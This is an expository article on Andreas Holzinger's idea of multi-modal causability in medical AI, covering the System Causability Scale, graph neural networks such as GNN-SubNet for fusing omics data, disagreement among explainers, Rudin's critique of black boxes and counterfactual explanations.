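# Andreas Holzinger on multi-modal causability, graph neural networks and information fusion

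## What causability is and why Holzinger wants it across several kinds of data

Causability is the measurable extent to which an explanation of an AI system's result gives a person causal understanding in a given context of use. The term comes from explainable AI, a branch of computer science that develops ways to trace how complex models reach their results. Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist then at the Medical University of Graz in Austria, coined it with Georg Langs and three other colleagues in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019). He has been a full professor at BOKU, the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna, since 2022, according to its staff page *Andreas Holzinger*. In *Towards multi-modal causability with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), he, Bernd Malle and two others extended the idea to "multi-modal" explanations,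 which draw on several kinds of data at once, such as tissue images, written reports and gene measurements.

The term "causability" responds to the problem that very accurate medical models are often the hardest to explain. In *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, Holzinger (2021) gives the example of a skin lesion classifier that a Stanford group presented in 2017. The group trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns from images, first on 1.3 million general images and then on about 130,000 clinical ones covering some 2,000 diseases. The network learned from only pixels and disease labels, and it performed about as well as dermatologists. However, it is what computer scientists call a black box. It is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, and no one can read a medical reason from them.

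Older medical programs did not have this difficulty. MYCIN, an expert system that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, applied logical rules written in readable symbols and could produce a trace of its steps. However, MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Statistical learning handled the uncertainty of real data much better, but without providing such a trace. Statistical models pick up correlations, some of which have no medical meaning. In *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023) mention a melanoma detector whose predictions varied with the marks that surgeons draw on the skin.

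### Explainability and causability

Holzinger and colleagues define explainability in technical terms, without reference to what a person knows. Explainability highlights the parts of the input or the model that contributed to the model's accuracy in training or to a particular prediction. Causability, by contrast, is the degree to which an explanation brings the expert who receives it to a specified level of causal understanding in a particular setting, judged by the explanation's effectiveness and efficiency and the user's satisfaction.

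An experiment on tissue images shows how far apart the two can be. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained neural networks to sort patches of stained tissue, 200 by 200 pixels each, into cancer and non-cancer. They then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score for its share in the decision. In the convolutional layers the rule was

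Rᵢ = Σⱼ (z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and z⁺ᵢⱼ is the positive contribution that neuron i made to it. Each neuron thus returns its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied.

For one test, the researchers planted a square of 5 by 5 pixels, in a colour close to that of the stain, in the top left corner of every cancer patch. The network trained on these patches reached 100% accuracy on the test set, and its heatmaps highlighted the square. This is a success for explainability because the heatmap identified the pixels the network had used, and a single patch was enough to expose the fault, as the test was meant to show. But the heatmap doesn't help a pathologist understand why the tissue counts as cancerous.

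A planted square is easy to recognise as an error, but a mistake involving real tissue is harder to spot. In two melanoma images from the same study, the network gave small positive scores to lymphocytes, immune cells that often gather in a tumour. Hägele and colleagues warn that a classifier may rely on lymphocytes instead of cancer cells if most of its cancer samples contain both. The heatmap would then highlight real, medically relevant cells without showing whether they are a sign of the disease or a response to it.

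Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to justify a diagnosis of steatohepatitis, a fatty inflammation of the liver. The pathologist listed about a dozen findings, including fatty change in about 30% of the tissue, swollen cells containing protein clumps (Mallory-Denk bodies), and neutrophils, a type of immune cell, around most of these swollen cells. Each finding has a weight and a causal role in a model of liver disease that the pathologist learned through training and experience. A heatmap of the same slide would show where the findings are, but not how they fit into that model.

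The 2019 paper summarises explainability as a property of a system and causability as a property of a person. The second description fits poorly with the paper's own definition, under which causability depends on the explanation, the reader and the setting together. The same heatmap could score high for causability with a specialist and low with a general practitioner. Holzinger seems to accept this in *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, a profile on the Austrian Science Fund's FWF scilog, which reports the view that no single explanation can suit everyone.

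### Measuring the quality of an explanation

The definition borrows its form from usability research, which judges a product by how effectively, how efficiently and how satisfactorily people can use it. Applied to explanations, effectiveness means an adequate level of detail, efficiency means a minimum of time and effort, and satisfaction concerns how well the explanation served the user's decision. Holzinger and colleagues want measures of all three at each level of the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

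- Association, P(y | x): what does a feature on the slide indicate about the disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z): if the doctor gives this treatment, will the patient recover?
- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): was it the treatment that cured the patient?

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) writes any statement, whether a doctor's or a machine's, as s = f(r, k, c), where r is a representation of some unknown fact, k is prior knowledge and c is context. A doctor's explanation refers by definition to a human model of the disease, while a machine's explanation refers to the machine's model, which in most cases consists of correlations. Measuring causability therefore requires either a causal machine model or a mapping between the machine's model and the human one.

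Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire modelled on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986 as a quick test of user interfaces. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum divided by 50. In the first trial, one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven items such as age, smoking and blood pressure. The ratings totalled 43, giving a score of 0.86. Holzinger and colleagues offered this as an illustration, and it can hardly count as more, because it had only one rater and tested a classic risk tool rather than a black box. They also concede that the intervals between the five answers may not be equal, so it is doubtful whether the ratings should be added at all.

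To check the scale, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) later translated it into Italian and asked 15 experts whether each item was necessary, as they report in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*. From the answers they computed a content validity ratio for each item, (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2), where nₑ is the number of experts who call the item necessary and N is the number of experts. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item necessary and 0 if exactly half do. They kept items that scored at least 0.49.

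| Item, shortened | Ottawa doctor's rating | Italian content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The data included the relevant known causal factors | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 | 0.88 |
| 3. I could change the level of detail | 5 | 1.00 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand | 5 | 0.88 |
| 5. The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 | 0.55 |
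| 6. I could use the explanations with my own knowledge | 3 | 0.88 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 | 0.88 |
| 8. Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 | 0.08 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 | 0.59 |
| 10. The explanations came in a timely and efficient way | 5 | 1.00 |

Item 8 failed, so the Italian version omits it. Of the nine remaining items, the one directly about causality had the weakest support. Five students then talked through the nine items aloud, which led to only small changes. Attanasio and Mortezapour advise caution because they did not test whether the scale gives stable results over time.

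The table also shows that only two of the ten items, 1 and 5, mention cause. A user who strongly disagrees with both and strongly agrees with the other eight produces a score of 42 points, or 0.84, which is almost the score of the Framingham tool. Agreement always counts in the system's favour, whereas the older usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will push the score up. The ratings also measure how well users think they have understood. Plass and colleagues, including Holzinger, warn that ambiguous explanations can feed confirmation bias, and a user affected by this bias would presumably rate the explanation highly.

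Researchers have used the scale rather loosely. Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, had 11 pathologists try a prognosis tool for tongue cancer and charted its explainability with items 2 and 8, neither of which concerns cause. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average response, although the 2020 paper gives no norm for causability. The figure resembles the usability scale's benchmark of 68 out of 100, but that scale is scored differently. According to *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), both scales put brevity ahead of absolute validity. The System Causability Scale is a reasonable way to collect users' opinions quickly, but so far there is little reason to treat its score as a measure of causal understanding.

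### Why several kinds of data

The 2019 liver diagnosis ended with the question "History of alcohol abuse?" The tissue looked like alcoholic liver disease, but the slide alone could not confirm this, so the pathologist needed the patient's history. Holzinger writes in the 2021 article that no single type of data captures all the factors needed to understand a disease. If the reasons for a result are spread over images, records and molecular measurements, an explanation based on only one of them will leave out part of the cause.

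Methods for combining such data already existed. Similarity Network Fusion, for example, links similar patients in a separate network for each type of data, then merges these networks into one. A related method, NEMO, does something similar for molecular data and can work with incomplete datasets without estimating the missing values. Holzinger grants that these models perform well but considers them far from daily practice as long as doctors cannot see and understand how the models reach a decision.

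As a remedy, the article proposes, but does not build, a system for comparing the machine's reasoning with the doctor's. Medical experts would set out their reasoning as a decision tree, with some branches for choices (order this test or not) and others for chance (a complication occurs or does not). The tree uses only some of the features available to the machine, but it can serve as a benchmark for the black box's reliability. The doctor would then question the system through an interactive interface, asking why the cells are smaller and closer together, or what would change if they were slightly bigger. This keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks, corrects or guides the AI's work. Holzinger wants people involved because they contribute conceptual knowledge that the models lack, and because they must stay in control for social, ethical and legal reasons. He adds that their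 involvement sometimes helps, but not always.

The paper with Malle, Saranti and Pfeifer, published in the journal *Information Fusion* in the same year, sets out the programme in technical terms. This account is based on its abstract, which contains a hypothesis, a research question and a thesis. The hypothesis is that using conceptual knowledge as a guide yields models that are more explainable, more robust and less biased, and that need less data. Conceptual knowledge here means what researchers in a field already know about its objects and their relations, such as which proteins interact. The expectation about data seems plausible, since a model that starts with known relations does not have to relearn them from patient data, and medical datasets are often small. The expectation about bias is plausible only if the stored knowledge is sound, because any gaps and errors in it would pass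 into the model.

The research question is how to build a single feature space for images, text and genomic data. A feature space here is a common set of coordinates in which a patch of tissue, a sentence from a report and a gene measurement could each have a position relative to the others. Pixels, words and gene readings have no natural common scale, so the proposal is to connect them by starting with knowledge bases, which are structured collections of established facts.

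The thesis is that graph neural networks are the method of choice because researchers can define causal links between features directly in the graph. Such a network operates on nodes and the links between them, and each node updates its values from those of its neighbours. Defining the links directly is attractive, but the hard part is knowing which links are causal before drawing them. A database entry recording that two proteins interact does not show which of them drives a disease, or whether either does. The abstract reports no experiment, so both the hypothesis and the thesis remained to be tested.

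### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption behind all of this, that medicine should use black boxes and then explain them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation added afterwards can never match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Heatmaps also show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph are nearly identical. Rudin would instead build models that people can understand from the start, and she calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate.

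Holzinger replies in a single passage that following this advice is not an option because it would mean giving up the best-performing methods. Whether he is right depends on the kind of data.

The reply now looks weak for tables of patient data. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models at recognising past heart attacks among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. One was an explainable boosting machine, a "glass-box" model that adds up separate readable curves for single features and pairs of features. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. After they removed two misleading features, the glass-box model reached 0.8430. The best of the others, a large pretrained model for tables,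 reached 0.8440 but took about 10,000 times as long to score the respondents. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the same type of glass-box model narrowly had the highest average of six methods over 40 datasets.

Interpretable models do not always match black boxes on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) includes a comparison on seven datasets that leaves out the explainable boosting machine. On six of them, XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees, beat every interpretable model tested. One gap was large, 0.942 against 0.878 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Even so, Holzinger could have known in 2021 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was doubtful for tables. The 2019 paper cites work on hundreds of thousands of patients in which interpretable models came close to the best black boxes.

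The reply was mainly about images, where the evidence is thinner. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), including Rudin, tested a mammography model that compares the edge of a breast mass with typical examples and derives the risk of cancer from the type of edge. They compared it with a black-box model built on the same underlying network, VGG-16. At classifying edges, both scored 0.95 on images from Duke, where the developers had trained them. On images from Emory University the interpretable model fell to 0.63 and the black box to 0.68, and on a commercial collection to 0.70 and 0.72, with overlapping margins of error. The interpretable design therefore lost little or no accuracy. But VGG-16 dates from 2014 and the Duke test set had only 78 images, so the result does not show that interpretable models can match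 the best current image models. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, only 21 of 371 studies used models designed to be interpretable from the beginning.

Holzinger has in mind a model that combines images, text and gene measurements. None of these comparisons involves such a model, so the reply remains untested for that case. A graph neural network is also a black box, so Rudin's objection applies to it.

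Causability is still needed when a model is readable. The two features that Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which they class as post-diagnostic. With these included, the glass-box model scored 0.893, about 0.05 higher. Both versions were fully readable, but a doctor who read the higher-scoring one for the causes of heart attacks would have found features that reflect a diagnosis among them.

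## How a graph neural network joins different kinds of data

How a graph neural network combines data depends mostly on what its nodes stand for. Sadeghi, Hajati and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in *Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration* (2026), and the nodes in these studies stood for brain regions, genes or proteins, or whole patients. If the nodes are proteins, each patient has a separate graph, which the network classifies as a whole. Patients used as nodes all belong to one large graph, and the network classifies each node. Proteins suit the 2021 thesis better because biologists already know many of the links between them, whereas a link between two patients usually means only that their data are similar.

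### From a list of proteins to a prediction

Researchers start by choosing nodes and links from existing knowledge. *Multi-omics disease module detection with an explainable Greedy Decision Forest* (2022) describes this preparation, although for a model made of decision trees rather than a graph neural network. The researchers took protein interactions from STRING, a public database that gives each interaction a confidence score. They kept the high-confidence interactions among genes relevant to cancer, which left 13,218 genes and about 6.9 million links. Then they attached two measurements from each kidney cancer patient to every node: gene expression (how actively the cells read a gene) and DNA methylation (chemical marks that can silence it). Matching the network to the patient data left 6,249 genes, fewer than half, for predicting survival.

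Next comes message passing, the step in which the nodes update their values. In the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a widely used type, the update rule is

hᵥ′ = MLP((1 + ε) hᵥ + Σᵤ hᵤ)

where hᵥ is the list of values at protein v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and ε is a fixed or learned number that gives the protein's own values extra weight. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with learned weights.

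Suppose a protein has expression 2 and methylation 1, written (2, 1), and its two neighbours have (0, 1) and (1, 3). With ε = 0 and without the learned layer, one step gives

(2, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 5)

The protein's values now reflect those of its neighbors in the graph. Expression and methylation are still separate, because the sum only adds values of the same type. The graph determines which proteins influence each other, and the multilayer perceptron, a learned layer, combines the two types of data.

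A second round brings in the neighbours' neighbours, and each later round reaches one step further. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that too many rounds can make the values of different nodes almost identical (over-smoothing) or require information from many distant nodes to fit into too few numbers (over-squashing).

After the last round, the network pools the nodes' values, for example by averaging them, into a single list of numbers for the patient. A final layer turns this list into a probability for each class, such as tumour or healthy tissue.

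### What images and text need first

Expression and methylation fit on the same node because both belong to a particular gene. A tissue image or a sentence from a report does not. Each type of data therefore needs an encoder, a network that turns the image or sentence into a list of numbers, followed by a projection into a shared space:

z = W f(x)

Here f is the encoder for that type of data, and W is a learned matrix that converts its output to a common length. If the image encoder produces 512 numbers and the text encoder 768, their matrices might convert both outputs to 128. Equal length does not make the numbers comparable, so training can also move the vectors for the same patient's image and report closer together and those for different patients further apart. Image and text nodes can then usefully exchange messages.

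Researchers can avoid this step by reducing images to a few measurements. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, applied the 2021 idea of fusing data in a graph to Alzheimer's disease. Their 2,212 nodes were patient records with demographic data, cognitive test scores, biomarkers and brain scans. From the scans, the model used only the thickness of certain brain regions and the volume of the hippocampus, which software had calculated beforehand. An explanation could therefore include a thin region, but not anything in the image that the software hadn't measured.

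Eleven experts assessed the explanations. In 71% of their responses, they confirmed that the explanations were correct, and they rated the explanations above six out of ten for understandability. Measuring causability requires feedback from the intended readers, which few studies of graph networks collect. The predictions are less convincing, because Tekkesinoglu and Pudas replaced missing and extreme values with averages from records with the same diagnosis, so the inputs contained hints of the answer. They also discuss the model's overreliance on demographic information.

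### How GNN-SubNet finds groups of proteins

The Holzinger group's main implementation of the idea is GNN-SubNet, which Pfeifer, Saranti and Holzinger published in 2022. They used it to search for disease subnetworks, which are groups of interacting proteins associated with a disease, in kidney, breast and lung cancer. *Modified GNN-SubNet* (Milchi, 2024) describes the procedure. Every patient is represented by the same protein interaction network, but the node values, which are gene expression and methylation, differ between patients. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) learns to classify the patients, and an explainer then scores the proteins. GNN-SubNet combines two kinds of gene data but does not use images or text.

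The explainer extends GNNExplainer, a method that looks for the parts of a graph that are enough to preserve a model's prediction. It gives each protein a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the protein's measurements by this value, and adjusts the mask m to minimise

−log P(y | G, m ⊙ X) + mean(m) + 0.1 · mean(H(m))

where P is the probability that the trained model assigns to class y, G is the network, X contains the measurements and ⊙ means multiplication protein by protein. The probability term favours masks that preserve the prediction. The mean of m penalises masks that mark everything as important. H is the entropy of each mask value, which is highest at 0.5, so the last term pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

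GNNExplainer produces a mask for one patient, whereas GNN-SubNet produces a single mask for the whole dataset. To do this, GNN-SubNet adds up the loss over a random sample of patients and draws a new sample every 50 rounds of optimisation. It converts the protein scores into weights on the links, and a community detection algorithm then divides the network into clusters and ranks them. The top cluster is the candidate disease subnetwork.

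A single mask suits a biologist who wants to know which proteins matter in kidney cancer in general, but it is less helpful to a doctor, whose patient may differ from the average. The mask also doesn't show whether high expression of a protein raises or lowers the risk, so a cluster is at most a good place to look for causes.

### Two tests from Delft

Two bachelor theses at Delft University of Technology, both from June 2024 and with the same supervisors, tested GNN-SubNet independently of Holzinger's group. They used kidney cancer data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data, and two main measures. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the model's prediction stays the same after noise replaces what the mask marks as unimportant. Sparsity is

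1 − H(p) / Hₘₐₓ

where p is each protein's share of the total importance, H is the entropy of these shares and Hₘₐₓ is the highest possible entropy. It is 0 if all proteins are equally important and 1 if a single protein has all the importance.

Milchi ran GNN-SubNet ten times and found a mean fidelity of about 0.86 and a mean sparsity of 0.04. An explainer would get a sparsity of 0.04 on a network of 100 proteins if it spread importance evenly over 83 of them and gave the other 17 none. Such low sparsity makes the good fidelity score less informative, because an explanation that keeps most of the input can preserve the prediction without singling out any proteins. Milchi suggests that the random starting values of the mask are partly responsible. The network's density may also contribute. It has about 4,780 proteins and more than a million interactions, so the average protein has over 200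 neighbours, and two rounds of message passing can spread its values across much of the graph.

The subnetworks also varied between runs. In one run, Pfeifer, Saranti and Holzinger had found that the most important subnetwork was a group of eight genes, including HOXB13, MEIS1 and MEIS2. That group never ranked first in Milchi's ten runs. Two modified versions, which computed a mask for each patient and then took the mean or median, each found it once. A group of 38 other proteins appeared most often across the three methods, and some have known connections to cancer.

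Milchi recommends fixing the random seed, the number that determines the starting values. This would make the output repeatable, but only because everyone would get the same one of several competing answers. Reporting which proteins recur over many seeds would be more informative. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* does this for genes, using GNNExplainer on antibiotic resistance in bacteria. Any two of the five seeds shared about 24 of their top 50 genes, and 19 genes were in the top 50 for all five.

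The other thesis, Janczak's *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks* (2024), tested whether GNN-SubNet depends on the GIN by comparing three architectures, each trained ten times.

| Architecture | Treatment of neighbours | Mean accuracy (range) | Fidelity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Adds them to the protein's own values | 0.69 (0.50–0.85) | 0.88 | 0.034 |
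| GCN | Averages them with the protein's own values | 0.61 (0.50–0.72) | 0.77 | 0.025 |
| GraphSAGE | Averages them but keeps the protein's own values separate | 0.87 (0.80–0.92) | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The GIN and the GCN sometimes learned to predict the same class for every patient, which gave an accuracy of 0.50. The GIN can tell apart as many differently shaped graphs as any network of its kind, but this strength is of little use when every patient's graph has the same shape.

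Janczak concludes from the similar explanation scores that GNN-SubNet works with different architectures. That seems fair, but the scores also show a weakness in the measures. Fidelity was almost the same for the GIN and GraphSAGE, although the GIN was 18 percentage points less accurate. Fidelity measures how well a mask fits the model, and a mask can fit a poor model well. The proteins it highlights may then have little to do with the disease.

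### Disagreement between explainers

The choice of explainer also affects which genes look important. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a graph network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from gene expression, methylation and microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), then applied four explainers to it. The explainers' lists of the 30 most important features overlapped only partly. Together, the lists yielded eighteen biological terms related to Alzheimer's. Ten came from SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by including and excluding it in many combinations, and two came from graph masking, a generalisation of GNNExplainer.

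Sadeghi and colleagues also compared each explainer's top 30 features with random sets of 30, using the explainer's own importance scores. The top features score higher by definition, so this comparison cannot show which explainer's list is right. In a broader comparison, *Explainable GNNs in Biomedicine*, Perez Zambrano (2025) found no explainer that was best on all measures. According to *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2023), explainers are more faithful on artificial graphs than on real ones.

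Artificial graphs have the advantage that the right answer is known. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals in small graphs and measured how much of the total importance fell on the correct nodes. When the signal was a hub (a node with many links) and its neighbours, layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the tissue heatmaps, put 92% of the importance on the correct nodes. Integrated gradients, which adds up the effects of gradually raising the inputs from a baseline to their real values, scored 93%, and GNNExplainer scored 68%. For a planted pathway, a connected group of five nodes, the first two methods scored 72% and GNNExplainer 50%.

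Higgins and colleagues then examined four well-known cancer genes in 1,222 breast tissue samples. With integrated gradients, importance peaked one step from the hub and then declined. For BRCA1, it was 0 at the hub, 0.047 at one step, 0.022 at two and 0.0014 at three. With GNNExplainer, importance instead rose from 0.005 at one step to 0.066 at four. They conclude that the disease signal often lies in a hub's neighbourhood and that GNNExplainer fails to recover it. This is a concern for GNN-SubNet, which builds on GNNExplainer, although GNN-SubNet's mask for a whole dataset may behave differently.

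Integrated gradients gives exactly 0 to any input that equals the baseline, which is usually zero. The zeros at the hub genes could therefore arise because the genes' own measurements were missing and entered the model as zeros, however important the genes were.

The number of links a protein has also matters. When Higgins and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank all proteins as possible hubs, the ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with that number. Some correlation is expected because many disease genes are hubs. But scientists have also studied some proteins much more than others and recorded more interactions for them, so an explainer's ranking may partly reflect how much each protein has been studied.

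### What fusion adds to accuracy

Combining data types usually helps, but often only a little. In *Comparative Analysis of Multi-Omics Integration Using Graph Neural Networks for Cancer Classification* (2025), the best model reached 95.90% accuracy with gene expression, microRNA and methylation, compared with 94.88% with methylation alone. The gain can be larger on harder tasks. In *GONet* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues predicted the stage of seven types of cancer. Their mean AUROC rose from 0.636 with protein measurements alone to 0.678 when they added gene expression and microRNA. Even 0.678 is modest, since guessing would score 0.5.

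The usual way to measure how much a data type contributes is to remove it and retrain the model. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that this can be unfair in a graph. If the links depend on how similar the patients' data are, removing one data type also changes the links.

It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. The part of GONet that compresses the measurements and ignores the interactions between molecules scored 0.963 on its own at telling subtypes of breast cancer apart. The part that uses the interaction network scored 0.856 on its own, and the complete system scored 0.966, so the interaction network can have added very little here.

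Biological knowledge appears to help more in *PPI-Net connects molecular protein interactions to functional processes in disease* (Higgins, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), which uses GNN-SubNet's basic design of one fixed protein network with different values for each patient. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for tumour and normal tissue, was 0.87 with the protein network alone and 0.93 with a hierarchy of known biological pathways added. But the hierarchy also adds layers to the model, so the improvement might not come from the biology.

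### Real networks against random ones

A better test is to replace the real network with a random one of similar size and shape. If the model performs equally well, the stored knowledge has not made it more accurate.

In several such tests, the real networks did little better than randomized ones. Hashir, Bertin and colleagues (2019), in *Is graph-based feature selection of genes better than random?*, compared seven major gene networks with random graphs, which captured dependencies in gene expression almost as well. In *Text mining-based word representations for biomedical data analysis and protein-protein interaction networks* (2021), graph networks performed about equally well on several cancer datasets whether or not the researchers shuffled the proteins' positions in the network.

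In the broadest test, *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) took 15 published models that build in known pathways and randomised the pathways while keeping the number of connections the same. The random versions did equally well in 12 cases and better in three. The random versions also found much the same disease genes. In one cancer model, the top 100 features included 21 known tumour-related genes with real pathways and 20 with random ones. This matters for explanations because researchers often treat finding familiar disease genes as evidence that a model has learned real biology. Caranzano and colleagues think the benefit comes from having fewer connections, whatever those connections are. They tested only pathways, and suggest protein interaction networks as a next step because these cover more genes.

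In other tests, the real networks did better. *DeepGAMI* (2023) reports that networks of known gene regulation were better than random ones for predicting schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease from several types of data. In *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (2024), a model of how cells respond to interventions did 24% better on average with the true network. But even with a random network, it outperformed three standard types of graph neural network, so much of its success must have come from its design.

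Hernández-Lorenzo, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) compared a brain-specific protein network with 200 randomised versions in *On the limits of graph neural networks for the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*. The real network did significantly better in at least eight of ten data splits for both outcomes they predicted. But their statistical test compared it with the average random network, and with so many random networks even a tiny advantage can be significant. None of their models significantly beat a simple one that used only APOE, the best-known risk gene for Alzheimer's.

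The amount of training data may explain some of the conflict. Ghosh Dastidar, Fridell and colleagues (2025), in *Prior knowledge informs graph neural networks to improve phenotype prediction from proteomics*, predicted a marker of diabetes from blood proteins in nearly 37,000 people. They linked proteins to their known functions and compared the model with copies in which they had shuffled the protein names. Their best model beat its shuffled copy when trained on a quarter or half of the data, but the two were nearly equal when trained on all of it. A smaller model benefited from the real links at every amount of data.

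This supports the 2021 hypothesis that conceptual knowledge reduces the need for data. It can't be the whole explanation, because biomedical datasets with many genes and few patients are common, and the 15 pathway models gained nothing from real pathways. Even the quarter in the diabetes study contained 5,858 people, far more than many hospitals could collect for a single cancer. Both Delft theses used only the real protein network. Running GNN-SubNet on shuffled versions of it would show whether its clusters depend on the known interactions.

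## How "what if" questions are asked and answered

An explainer scores how much each protein mattered to a prediction, but a doctor may also want to know what would have been different if a protein's value had been lower. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two different answers. It can mean a small change to the input that would make the model produce a different output, or what would have happened to the patient if someone had changed one of the causes. The position paper *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler* (Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes both. The second of the three research areas it proposes for medical AI is causal models and counterfactuals.

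### The nearest input and the causal model

Finding the nearest input that changes the output requires only the trained model. A search algorithm looks for an input that is as close as possible to the original but receives a different label. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, used a typical version, which minimises

100 · [label unchanged] + Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ

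where xᵢ is the original value of feature i and xᵢ′ is the new value. Dividing by the feature's range puts different units on a common scale, and the weight wᵢ makes a feature more or less costly to change. The bracket equals 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the penalty of 100 rules out almost any candidate that leaves the label as it was. Nothing in the formula checks whether one feature could really change while the others stay put.

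Such a counterfactual can still be useful to a doctor. If a tiny change would reverse the prediction, the patient is a borderline case, and Holzinger and colleagues suggest that the doctor should not rely fully on the model.

The question about the patient requires a structural causal model, a set of equations of the form

Xᵣ := fᵣ(X_pa(r), Uᵣ)

X_pa(r) stands for the direct causes of Xᵣ (its "parents"), and Uᵣ is noise, which covers everything unobserved. The sign := means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal graph, which must not contain loops. The noise terms must also be independent of each other. This assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that no unobserved factor influences two of the variables at once.

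With such a model, the 2022 paper computes a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what was observed.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the chosen value.
3. Prediction: calculate the other variables from the new equations and the inferred noise.

Abduction is what makes the answer specific to one patient. It preserves whatever distinguishes this patient from others with the same causes.

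Suppose two measurements follow X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = 2X₁ + U₂, and a classifier labels a patient ill when X₁ + X₂ is at least 3. A patient with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 3 has a sum of 4, so the classifier labels the patient ill. Would the label have been different if X₁ had been 0?

Changing X₁ to 0 and leaving X₂ alone gives a sum of 0 + 3 = 3, so the label is still "ill". In the causal model, abduction gives U₂ = 3 − 2 · 1 = 1. The action sets X₁ to 0, and the prediction is X₂ = 2 · 0 + 1 = 1. The sum is now 0 + 1 = 1, so the label changes to "not ill".

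The two methods also give different answers for how far X₁ would have to fall. If X₂ stays at 3, the label changes only when X₁ drops below 0, which is impossible if X₁ is, for example, a concentration in the blood. In the causal model, X₂ falls by two units for every unit that X₁ falls, so the label changes once X₁ drops below 2/3.

Measurements alone cannot confirm the causal model. A hidden factor H could drive both variables, with X₁ = H and X₂ = 2H + U₂, and the patients' data could look exactly the same as before. But X₁ would no longer influence X₂, so setting it to 0 would leave X₂ at 3 and the label at "ill". Telling the two models apart requires an experiment or prior knowledge. Holzinger and colleagues concede that a causal model covering all the relevant factors is typically missing.

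Even the causal calculation gives only the label the classifier would assign. To determine whether the patient would have been healthy, the model also needs an equation for the disease itself.

### Counterfactual paths and CLARUS

In his 2021 article on multi-modal causability, Holzinger proposed organising nearest-input counterfactuals as a graph. Its nodes are features, and its links, which he calls "counterfactual paths", are combinations of features, with weights that reflect the distance between counterfactuals. The first version of the graph would come from the data alone. A decision forest would then provide a single simplified tree showing which combinations of values lead to which result, and the doctor would use this tree to correct the graph. Ideally, the automatically generated paths would match the ends of the branches in the doctor's own decision tree.

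This scheme works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. For the same reason, it doesn't show what causes what. The answer to Holzinger's question about slightly bigger cells, for example, depends on whether the spacing between cells changes with their size, and in real tissue bigger cells would probably also lie closer together. The article contains no experiment, so it is still unclear whether doctors could use such a graph.

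*CLARUS* (2024) presents a working prototype for graph neural networks. The platform shows a patient's network with relevance scores for genes and interactions, computed by explainers such as GNNExplainer. An expert can add or delete nodes and links, then rerun the model's prediction or retrain the model. The paper calls this a "manual counterfactual" because the expert, rather than an algorithm, chooses the change.

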